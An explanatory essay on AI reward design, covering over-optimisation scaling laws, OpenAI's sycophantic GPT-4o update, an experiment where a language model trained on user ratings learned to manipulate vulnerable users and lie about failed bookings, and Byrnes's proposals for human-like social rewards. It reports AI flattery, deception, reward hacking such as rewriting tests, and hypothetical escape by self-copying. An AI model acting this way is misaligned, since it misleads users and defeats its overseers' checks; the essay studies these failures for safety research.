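If over-optimisation comes from relying on a reward model too heavily, a designer needs to know how heavily is too much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of ratings. According to their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

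The logarithm appears because comparisons are an inefficient way to find an exceptional answer. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and raters never make mistakes. Comparing every pair among 10 answers takes 45 comparisons, and the best answer is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 answers, it takes 4,950 comparisons, and the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 answers, it takes 499,500 comparisons, and the average for the best rises only to 3.2.

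Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model, the best achievable quality closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the results for that model don't distinguish between the two, but they do show that returns diminish very quickly. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices.

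This gives a designer a principled way to set the distance limit, which should grow in proportion to log M. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would roughly double the limit. The stopping point depends on how much the ratings can reveal, so it reflects a limit on confidence and does not show how much approval is enough. The method still needs to be tested with human raters, because a network again took their place, and with a language model that is actually trained by reinforcement learning.

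Aouad and colleagues describe a limit of this kind as the consensus remedy, and list others that reduce over-optimisation. One is to train several reward models and trust a score less when their scores differ. This should catch errors caused by too few ratings, but it is unlikely to catch flattery, because if most raters like compliments, all the reward models will score them higher.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

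*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites studies by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which language models tended to flatter users by confirming their beliefs. There was some evidence that RLHF contributed, but it was unclear how much, because a model may also pick up flattery from the human writing it first learns to imitate.

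The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the 27th the company had seen enough problems with the update to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

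The update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but when rewards are added together, changes that are harmless individually can jointly favor flattery. Suppose the main reward makes a flattering answer 0.3 worse than a plain one, and each of two changes makes it 0.2 better. With either change alone, the plain answer still earns more. With both, the flattering answer earns 0.1 more, so training favors it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or say how much each change contributed, so thumbs-up ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

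OpenAI's tests failed for a related reason. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. Users liked the new version, but measuring whether users are pleased is a poor way to detect a fault in a reward for pleasing them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded positively. Its launch checks included no specific test for flattery.

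OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A written rule affects what a model learns only if the reward or the training examples enforce it, and here the enforcement seems to have been too weak.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the numbers looked good. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on people to notice a fault after the reward has produced it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes a passage about the reward itself from the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's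 use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading bad advice, long before she finds out that it was bad.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams and colleagues had already explored how much worse this could get. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They then collected new conversations, trained on the new ratings, and repeated the cycle.

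In one setting, users told the model about a temptation, such as drug use, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them to give in. In another, the model tried to book a flight or something similar for the user, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. In a third, users asked whether they should try something harmful that they had never done before. In a fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

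Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions and agreed with users' political views, however extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave badly.

Real users would not all reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users giving good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it was told about their character, and gave everyone else sensible advice.

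Suppose harmful encouragement gets a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while good advice gets 0. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would average −0.96, but encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice would average 0.02. A model that can tell the users apart should therefore learn to target the vulnerable ones. A developer watching the average rating would barely notice, because it would rise by only 0.02.

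The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed in examples from standard safety training, which had little effect even when these made up three-quarters of the data. They also had a separate language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was worse at catching this form of deception.

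Standard tests didn't help much either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples improved some scores without removing the behaviour. When the researchers asked a model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive her. A developer who read this might therefore have noticed something wrong, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

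All the susceptible users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed the simulator to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify such users even if they are few, but not how many real people would reward bad answers. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the person rating its answer and can't tailor its behaviour to her. They can still be misled as a group. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

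### Rewarding measured consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that ratings are the wrong kind of reward for more capable agents. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

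"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes rewards based on the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert could judge a cake recipe by reading it, but it would be better to have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted. A health assistant could earn rewards for changes in its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor for its student's exam results. The paper lists dozens of other quantities that an agent could measure, including profit, energy consumption, hunger and "likes".

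An agent that pursued only one such quantity would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton add a second level. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her reports of how satisfied she is would adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning. Singh and colleagues similarly searched for the reward function that produces the fittest agent, but here the user's satisfaction replaces the agent's fitness.

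The proposal would supply a standard of error, which approval lacks. A tutor trained on ratings receives a reward of 0.41 for telling a student that her accent is perfect, whereas one trained on exam results receives none unless the compliment helps her learn. But the exam doesn't determine how many marks are worth an hour of lost sleep, or when her Spanish is good enough to stop. The upper level makes those decisions based on her satisfaction. Approval therefore still controls the training, but it does so by selecting the rewards instead of rewarding each answer directly.

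A consequence can also mislead if the agent measures it too soon. In Williams and colleagues' third setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Their ratings reflected a real experience, but the model learned from them to push people towards harm. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but the difficulty is general. Asking users a year later would give a better answer but leave the agent with very little feedback to learn from.

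### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton that their proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem, meaning nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent want what its designers intend. He repeats the core of his argument in *Reward Function Design*.

Part of the problem is reward hacking. An agent that earns points when its program passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. A health assistant rewarded for lowering the user's heart rate might tamper with the watch that measures it. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent one more thing to tamper with. Byrnes's deliberately extreme example is an agent that kidnaps people's families to force those people to give it good ratings.

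He also thinks that correction can come too late. An agent uses its value function to choose between plans, but that function may be wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. The reward can correct the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. The delay is fine for a mouse that takes a wrong turn in a corridor. If an agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction may never reach it.

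The objection that bears most directly on approval is Byrnes's point that a learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a household robot breaks a plate and loses 10 points of reward if its owner finds out. If it confesses, it loses 10. If it hides the pieces and she finds them one time in ten, it loses 1 on average. The owner could make hiding worse than confessing by raising the penalty for a concealed plate above 100, but only if she knows how often she misses one, and that rate will keep changing if the robot gets better at hiding things.

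Silver and Sutton's paper offers a partial reply. The reward network is supposed to adapt as users respond, so that it can "identify and correct any misalignment". This should work for faults that users notice and that do no lasting damage before they are corrected. The GPT-4o update had such a fault, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release began. Adapting the network doesn't resolve Byrnes's cases, in which users don't notice the fault or can't undo it.

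Companies have a strong commercial reason to remove cheating that customers can detect, because an agent that fakes its test results is useless to the people who pay for it. One could argue that they will therefore have to overcome reward hacking before they can build very capable systems. But the model that learned to target 2% of users gave the other 98% sensible advice and passed the standard tests, so most of its customers would have had no complaint.

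How much this matters depends on where an agent's behaviour comes from. Byrnes directs his argument mainly at future systems that learn as he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human text. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that imitation keeps a model's behaviour roughly human. Silver and Sutton can't easily use this defence, because they want agents to depend much less on human data. Williams and colleagues' results also weaken it, because a few rounds of training on ratings were enough to overcome the model's earlier training in the situations they tested. These results are some evidence for the milder part of Byrnes's argument. The stronger part, about kidnappings and escapes, rests on reasoning about agents that neither side has built.

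Byrnes has considered stopping the learning process early, before the agent's motives fit the reward closely enough for the agent to exploit the reward's flaws. Gao and colleagues found that the distance penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Byrnes thinks a single cut-off is too crude, because the agent also needs to keep learning what is good and bad in new situations. He is more hopeful about rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, since an agent that hides a broken plate from its owner still has to think about the plate.

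## Approval computed from the agent's own thoughts about people

A reward function with access to a robot's thoughts could penalise the robot for planning to hide a broken plate, even if its owner never found the pieces. Byrnes's proposal for approval depends on this possibility. He thinks human brains already do something similar, and that this helps explain why many people stay honest when nobody is watching.

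### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores, thumbs-up ratings and exam results are behaviorist rewards. He thinks almost every other reward in the technical literature is too, with exceptions such as curiosity bonuses, which depend on the agent's own predictions. The alternative is a reward function that also depends on some of what the agent represents internally, such as the thought that its owner is upset.

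Rewards for behaviour can teach an agent to avoid getting caught, as in the example of the broken plate. Byrnes worries that an agent that learns this lesson in a laboratory might generalise it, acting cooperatively while it waits for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there.

Byrnes compares this agent with himself by imagining that a supernatural being offers him a button every day, and that nobody will ever know whether he presses it. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, so he refuses. The laboratory agent is also offered worse and worse trades with no risk of discovery, but its reward gives it no reason to refuse. Byrnes says he has a reason, because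 thinking about the aliens' suffering is as unpleasant for him as stubbing a toe.

The example shows what a reward for thoughts could do, but it is weak evidence about people, who often accept harm to distant strangers for small conveniences. One can also escape an unpleasant thought by thinking about something else, a problem Byrnes takes seriously.

### Why the penalty doesn't wear off

An agent that dislikes a thought at first might learn from experience to stop disliking it. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, uses a spider to explain the problem. Evolution could build a brain that detects a large spider in view, but there is no direct way to detect one nearby and out of sight. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, a person could close her eyes and feel better. She might go on fearing the unseen spider for a while because it resembles the seen one, but her value function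 would soon learn the difference.

Byrnes suggests that brains solve this problem by generalising before they compute the reward. A learned predictor responds to the thought of a nearby spider much as it would to the sight of one and triggers a real penalty, so the value function has nothing to unlearn.

The same difference would matter for the robot. Suppose it starts with a reward estimate of −8 for hiding a broken plate, because hiding one reminds it of times when its owner was upset. If its reward depends only on what she does, and she never finds the pieces, every hidden plate earns 0. If each reward moves the estimate halfway towards 0, the estimate goes from −8 to −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, so after four plates little discourages the robot from hiding another. Now suppose a detector identifies the thought of an upset owner in the robot's internal activity and subtracts 8 from the reward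 whenever it occurs. If hiding a plate always brings that thought to mind, the estimate stays at −8.

This works only if the detector doesn't learn from the hidden plates. If its output also halved each time the owner failed to appear, the penalty would fade as before. Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids this by letting its detector of other people learn only when the senses confirm that somebody is there. The detector still responds to thoughts at other times. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends.

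He describes the general problem in terms of "sculpting", the process by which learning fits an agent's desires to its reward. Too much sculpting produces an agent that exploits every error in the reward function. With too little, the agent's desires depend on the order in which it learned things and may extend unpredictably to new situations. Pausing one detector in certain circumstances is more selective than stopping all learning at a fixed time.

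Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, has since corrected part of this account and now thinks he was mistaken to associate paused learning with kindness. Paused learning by itself produces things like phobias, and a fear of dogs that never updates doesn't make a person kinder. The important feature of the button case is that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering.

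### From noticing a person to feeling proud

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, hypothesizes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem computes such a reward. Nobody has identified the groups of neurons this circuit would require.

The circuit has to solve what a 2026 preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls a symbol grounding problem. On Byrnes's view, the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, while genes specify the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes can't specify in advance which of a person's cortical neurons will come to represent "my friend is pleased with me", so they can't simply connect those neurons to reward.

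The first step in his solution is to detect people, using simple inborn detectors for faces, ways of walking, voices and soft touch. These detectors train a predictor that also responds when a person only thinks about someone, so its output roughly indicates that the person is thinking of someone.

The second step is to guess what that other person feels. The signal briefly and involuntarily draws attention away from the sensations of one's own body. The brainstem then treats any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's. For example, suppose someone who has learned to associate losing a game with sadness sees Drew lose. The thought of Drew brings up losing, which brings up sadness, and the brainstem attributes that sadness to Drew. According to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier post in Byrnes's introductory series, this has little to do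 with empathy in the everyday sense, because the same fast reaction lets people enjoy a rival's misery.

The third step turns the guess into a reward that depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether she is thinking about the agent.

| | She is thinking about something else | She is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: her pleasure feels good and her suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: her good feelings about oneself feel good, and her bad ones feel bad |
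| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: her suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

Byrnes gives no equation, but his description suggests a product:

r = f × a × v

Here v is the feeling attributed to the other person, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the bodily arousal the person provokes, which reflects how important they seem. Suppose f = 1 for both an admired teacher (a = 3) and a stranger (a = 0.5). Mild pleasure from the teacher (v = 1) then gives a reward of 3, while delight from the stranger (v = 4) gives 2. The product is only a rough summary, because Byrnes expects the effects of friendship and enmity to differ in kind, not only in sign.

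The circuit produces approval when a person thinks about someone who is thinking about them, so approval needs no detector of its own. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, another of Byrnes's 2025 posts, Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

The last step can happen when a person is alone. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels good at once, although nothing around her has changed. She can also get a fainter version of the same reward by imagining what her friends would think if they could see her. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) identifies this fainter reward with pride. If a teenager's friends like baggy jeans, he feels a little proud whenever he wears them, because he half-consciously imagines his friends seeing him. Byrnes wouldn't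 be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day.

He thinks this habit also shapes what people regard as their real desires. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire readers, she will tend to see reading as what she truly wants and blame restlessness when she goes for a walk instead. If they admire walkers, she will regard reading as the bad habit. Thinking about oneself is like seeing oneself from outside, so it feels better to acknowledge desires that others admire.

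If Byrnes is right, approval has some of the features it seemed to lack as an unregulated reward. The sensor is a person's guess about how someone else feels, and the other person's importance sets the size of the reward. When the other person is present, her actual reactions can correct the guess. Approval still has no setpoint. People who get ten thousand small rewards a day don't seem to reach a point where they have had enough, and Byrnes compares the habit to an addiction.

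### How much evidence there is

The main argument for the circuit is that one mechanism would explain a lot of social behavior. Byrnes derives from it a desire to help, credit-seeking, blame-avoidance, flattery and the pursuit of status. It would also explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. If sociopaths have unusually low arousal, it might explain sociopathy too, because multiplying by a small value of a would weaken all four rewards without affecting hunger.

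Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, explains the same behaviour differently, arguing that pride, shame and guilt are adaptations to separate problems. Pride encourages people to achieve things that make others value them more, shame limits the damage when discreditable information gets out, and guilt prompts people to repair relationships with those they have shown too little regard. Byrnes used to believe in a dedicated drive to be liked and admired, but now thinks the desire is one effect of the broader circuit. Both accounts predict that people take pride in what others value, so finding that they do doesn't favour either one.

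One commenter on "Social drives 2" accepted that Approval Reward could make people follow norms but doubted that it could make them start punishing others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that one values honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons at those who make their lives worse, such as a sister who wants sushi when they want pizza. Everyone then learns that anger is a sign of what a person values, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to impress someone who admires honesty. The commenter found this plausible, but the account depends on a rule for when a friend starts to seem like an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

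A commenter on *Social drives 1* asked about envy of a friend's success, gratitude, and guilt over things that nobody will discover. Byrnes answered each question, but the commenter complained that he seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along, and suggested experiments. One would measure facial muscle activity while people switched between admiring and condemning the same person, since Byrnes thinks nobody can do both at exactly the same moment.

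Byrnes was doubtful, because he could easily explain either result. He said much of his reply was early brainstorming and acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. A theory that can explain either result of an experiment gets no support from it. Recording from the proposed neurons would be a much better test. Liu and colleagues made recordings of this kind from neurons in mice that respond to isolation. Byrnes cites their work as evidence for a loneliness drive, which he thinks is separate from this circuit.

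A machine could use the design even if the brain doesn't. But Byrnes is optimistic mainly because some people turn out kind and honest, which shows that some reward function can produce such motives in the right conditions. If he has misidentified that reward function, the existence of such people isn't evidence that his design would work.

### Why he wants both sympathy and approval

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes proposes building only the top row of the table into a machine. Sympathy Reward alone would make an agent want people to feel pleasure, by whatever means. A powerful agent with no other motive might strap everyone down and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this, because people don't admire someone who ignores their wishes. An agent that cared what people thought of it would have a reason to respect what they want for themselves.

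Approval may also help keep a sympathetic agent from ignoring suffering. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so the agent can get relief either by helping or by looking away. The coupled drives in Yoshida and Man's simulations have the same weakness. People also find ways to see a sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than human or actually fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone ever keeps looking than why people look away. Part of his answer is that it feels good to imagine others admiring one's compassion. Anxiety may also contribute, since it makes some thoughts hard to avoid.

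The right balance between the two rewards is unknown. With too much sympathy the agent pursues pleasure regardless of the consequences, and with too little the sympathy has no effect, so Byrnes argues that a workable strength should lie in between. But there may be no such strength, because any sympathy strong enough to have an effect might already do harm. In a discussion under *Reward Function Design*, he expects that designers will have to find such settings partly by trial and error. But tests can differ from the real world in important ways. An agent could pass a test by showing compassion for other AI systems and still be indifferent to people.

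### Three ingredients for a machine

For the brain-like systems he has in mind, Byrnes lists three ingredients.

| Ingredient | Options | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward function can identify | Give the machine similar emotions and copy the brain's method of labelling them; let it learn from watching people, then find and label the concepts inside it; or build the concepts by hand | Leans towards finding and labelling |
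| Use of those concepts when the machine notices or thinks about people | Imitate the brain, with detectors for faces and voices and some reward for paying attention to people | Sees no other plausible option |
| Rewards that those thoughts trigger | Videos of people for sympathy, and live conversation for approval | Sees no other option |

The first ingredient is the hardest. A programmer could type in a list of emotions, but most of the work is in getting a machine to learn which faces, voices and situations go with each one. Finding the concepts inside a trained network avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which patterns of activity count as embarrassment or relief. Byrnes thinks a detailed model of human emotions and moods would help with every option, but says nobody has one.

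Byrnes would like to leave out both rewards for enemies by fixing f above zero, but he concedes that the machine might need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. The brain supposedly guesses another person's feeling by briefly treating one of its own feelings as that person's, so a machine without spite might fail to recognise spite in others. He doesn't think the machine needs spite to oppose bullies, because sympathy for their victims should be enough.

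Simple detectors would probably be enough for the second ingredient, since software can already recognise faces and speech. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and not animals, reasoning that people mostly want animals treated well and the machine would care what people want.

The third ingredient needs live conversation because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine. For example, a person gives the machine a problem, it solves the problem, and she says "great!" The designers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts.

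*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* would make the third ingredient less important. It suggests that anyone who simulates other people well enough to get along with them already has a weak drive to fulfil their preferences. A machine that became good at simulating people might then acquire much of the right motivation without a special reward. Byrnes, however, thinks a learned desire disappears unless some reward keeps supporting it. Yoshida and Man's results favour him slightly, since agents that could see a partner's hunger rarely fed the partner unless its hunger also affected their own reward. But those agents only read a number, which is much simpler than simulating a person.

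### Two routes to pride in honesty

With live approval, a machine gets its reward even if a person says "great!" to a wrong answer that sounds right, just as a chatbot gets a thumbs-up for flattery. Byrnes therefore wants the machine to be proud of its honesty, and he describes two ways people come to be proud of something.

Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, people he admires think highly of wine experts, and he becomes an expert because he enjoys their approval, real or imagined. On the "desire-first" route, he starts out loving the taste of wine, and that love gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

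The person-first route is easier to build but gives the designer poor control. Suppose the machine seeks the approval of a man named Hugh. Hugh approves of honesty, but also of pleasant surprises, agreement and answers that merely sound honest. These occasions share only Hugh's show of approval, so the machine will probably learn to make him show it. Byrnes expects this to produce an ordinary desire for status, with lying and cheating where they help.

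Byrnes doubts that the machine would learn honest methods before dishonest ones, so designers may not be able to prevent dishonesty by pausing its learning in between. Seeming honest affects Hugh's reactions within seconds, so a machine that predicts them will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

On the desire-first route, the designer would start with an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, neither of which has anything to do with people. A learning-progress bonus might supply the delight. These preferences don't make a machine safe, since any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion. Byrnes hopes they would grow into pride in being accurate and clear with other people.

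Byrnes suggests two ways this could happen. In the first, Bob finds wine exciting, so he comes to admire people who talk about it with enthusiasm, and then he imagines those people admiring him. The second is more obscure. *Social drives 2* describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says repeatedly that he doesn't care, but gives in and watches, and the boy beams. The boy's excitement seems to get attached to the person watching, so he experiences approval that nobody is giving.

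In 2025 Byrnes explained this pride as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be a poor foundation for a safe machine, because an intelligent one would discover the mistake and lose the pride. By 2026 he suspected that the cause was some kind of interference between thoughts, which might last even in a machine that knew people's tastes differ. He hasn't settled the question, which he calls fairly concrete and says seems very important.

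Byrnes bases his preference for this route partly on his own personality. He thinks his dislike of confusion and delight in understanding explain both his unusual scruples about honesty and his urge to share what he has worked out. But these traits needn't go together. A person who loves understanding may also enjoy knowing what others don't, and the boy who wants an audience for his victory might still exaggerate his score. Comparing many people could show whether those who most dislike confusion are also more honest in private. Byrnes plans to study research on personality, though his stated aim is the more general one of finding out how inborn drives lead to different adult motives.

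Byrnes admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about people would propose such a roundabout way of making a machine honest. A pessimist would conclude that the plan has many parts that could fail in new circumstances. Byrnes also sees grounds for hope, because the plan may rest on a simpler principle that nobody has recognised.

### Who counts as a person

The machine's detectors have to respond to the right beings. If they miss some people, the machine may care no more about those people than most of us care about bacteria. If they respond to too much, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Even in humans, inborn detectors alone don't determine which beings a person cares about. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them because her friends do, and people sometimes stop caring about others because not caring is more comfortable.

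One commenter on Byrnes's notes pointed out that concern can also fade by degrees. A machine might recognise everyone as a person but give little weight to those who are far away or hold different beliefs, and so end up serving one nation's security above all else. The formula above allows this, because a is low for a stranger who seems unimportant. Fixing f above zero prevents the machine from hating people, but it could still neglect them. A designer could also set a minimum for a, but would then have to decide how much a stranger should matter.

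The same commenter suspected that the processes that create friends also create enemies, and that a more capable system would resist attempts to separate the two. The commenter gave no evidence, but Byrnes's difficulty leaving out spite suggests that they may be hard to separate completely.

### What happens when the agent can't be caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on his second worry, which he presents as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist says that this works only because being caught is always slightly plausible, and that a machine far more capable than the people around it might find being caught so implausible that it never imagines it.

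In the broken plate example, the robot receives a penalty of 10 if its owner finds out that it hid a plate. If she finds one hidden plate in a thousand, the average penalty for hiding one is only 0.01. Pride might add a penalty of 3 for acting dishonestly. That penalty may shrink along with her chance of finding the pieces if the robot's pride depends on imagining her face when she finds them, but it stays at 3 if the robot simply dislikes being dishonest.

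The optimist replies that people care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though neither will appear in person. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. If he were only trying to avoid disapproval, he should worry more about annoying people than about those lies. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest and correct.

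Human experience with power is less encouraging. *Social drives 2* explains that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because Approval Reward makes flatterers pleasant company, they can choose their company, and their subordinates want to please them. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew as an exception, who held great power in Singapore for some thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. A very capable machine could go further than choosing flatterers and change people until they adored it.

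The same post claims that Approval Reward makes people reluctant to break norms even when they are certain nobody will find out. The reluctance may be slight, like the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside. Byrnes says the answer is clearly yes only in the short term. He currently thinks some forms of pride could survive an extreme difference in power, but only in the right set-up, and his best guess at one is the desire-first route.

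### Keeping the detectors up to date

The third worry concerns the detector that learns only when people are present. Suppose it has learned to recognise dishonesty from examples that people have labelled. If the detector keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually learn people's errors, because the machine will reach situations that they label wrongly, for instance after it invents a technology that nobody knows how to judge. If the detector stops learning, the machine's other concepts will still change, and activity that once meant "I am misleading her" may come to mean something else.

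Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, and says he ended up rejecting every plan because of one or the other. He now thinks designers should mostly accept the first outcome and let the detectors keep learning, because people already live with that problem. This makes it harder to rely on the frozen detector that kept the penalty for hidden plates at −8. A compromise would be to let the detector learn only from cases people had examined carefully, but a machine good at hiding plates would also influence which cases they examined.

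A comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considers whether an agent might escape a painful thought by unlearning the concepts behind it. For example, a computer security expert might realise, thanks to her training, that someone is about to get hurt. She could avoid such thoughts by forgetting her training, but she would also lose her income and status. An agent is therefore fairly unlikely to unlearn useful concepts, though this reasoning applies less to a concept that does little except cause guilt.

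Another commenter on the 2026 notes proposed that the machine should predict where changes to its values would lead and refuse, for example, a change that would end in torture. Byrnes similarly hopes that a machine with good values would use foresight to protect them. The commenter added that the machine shouldn't defend every arbitrary concept it starts with, so somebody would still have to decide which ones deserve protection.

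Sympathy could also gradually override pride. A machine that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might shift the norms a little at a time until people accepted the heroin. Byrnes's optimist answers that a machine with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. That is possible, but it assumes the machine's pride covers the long-term effects of its actions as well as its conduct in the moment.

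### Whether the motives need to be human-like

Some critics think there are easier ways to make a machine safe. One commenter recommended training machines to be risk-averse, as William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed. Such a machine would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power, whatever its other goals were, so designers wouldn't have to read its thoughts or give it social feelings.

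Byrnes replied with an example in which people ask a machine how to stop somebody else's dangerous AI. The machine could rebel, which would succeed half the time and otherwise leave it with nothing. It could give honest advice, which earns a modest reward if people follow it and nothing if they don't. Or it could tell people what they want to hear, for a small but certain reward. If people follow honest advice less than half the time, rebellion offers a larger reward with a higher chance of getting it, so even a very cautious machine should prefer rebellion to honesty. Making the machine more cautious can discourage rebellion, but it also encourages flattery, because a cautious machine favors the certain reward.

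The commenter called this a real flaw but thought that honest work would succeed far more often if people let the machine act without approving each step. Byrnes objected that a machine with that much freedom could take what it wanted at no risk. The exchange ended without agreement, but it does show that caution alone won't make a machine tell people unwelcome truths, which is the main thing Byrnes wants from pride. It doesn't show that social rewards would do better.

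*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues more generally against imitating people. It says a machine's motives need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, whatever concepts or drives lie behind them. On this view, a designer could settle for a machine that reliably refused to deceive anyone, even if it felt nothing like pride. The essay concedes that a machine with long-term aims might still find a harmful plan that its principles allow.

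The disagreement depends partly on how unfamiliar those situations will be. Byrnes assumes that the first machines of this kind will soon become far more capable than people, so testers could never show them most of what they will face. He wants the machines to have motives that people have some experience of, because that experience helps predict how the motives might go wrong. Even so, he says he hates his favourite plan, expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse.

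## Limiting and combining rewards that have no natural stopping point

Even if a machine's reward for approval worked as Byrnes hopes, it would have no setpoint. A designer can impose a limit, but then has to decide how to weigh the limited reward against housework, charging and the machine's other purposes.

### Caps, curves and invented setpoints

Capping the reward for each compliment doesn't give a robot a reason to stop. If the cap is 1, a robot that hears a compliment at every step still collects 1 each time. The limit has to apply to a running total, such as n, the number of compliments the robot has heard today. The table shows the reward for one more compliment under two such limits and, in the last column, under the earlier target of ten compliments a day.

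| Compliment | Hard cap: min(n, 10) | Saturating curve: 10(1 − e^(−0.3n)) | Setpoint: −(n − 10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.59 | 19 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 11th | 0 | 0.13 | −1 |
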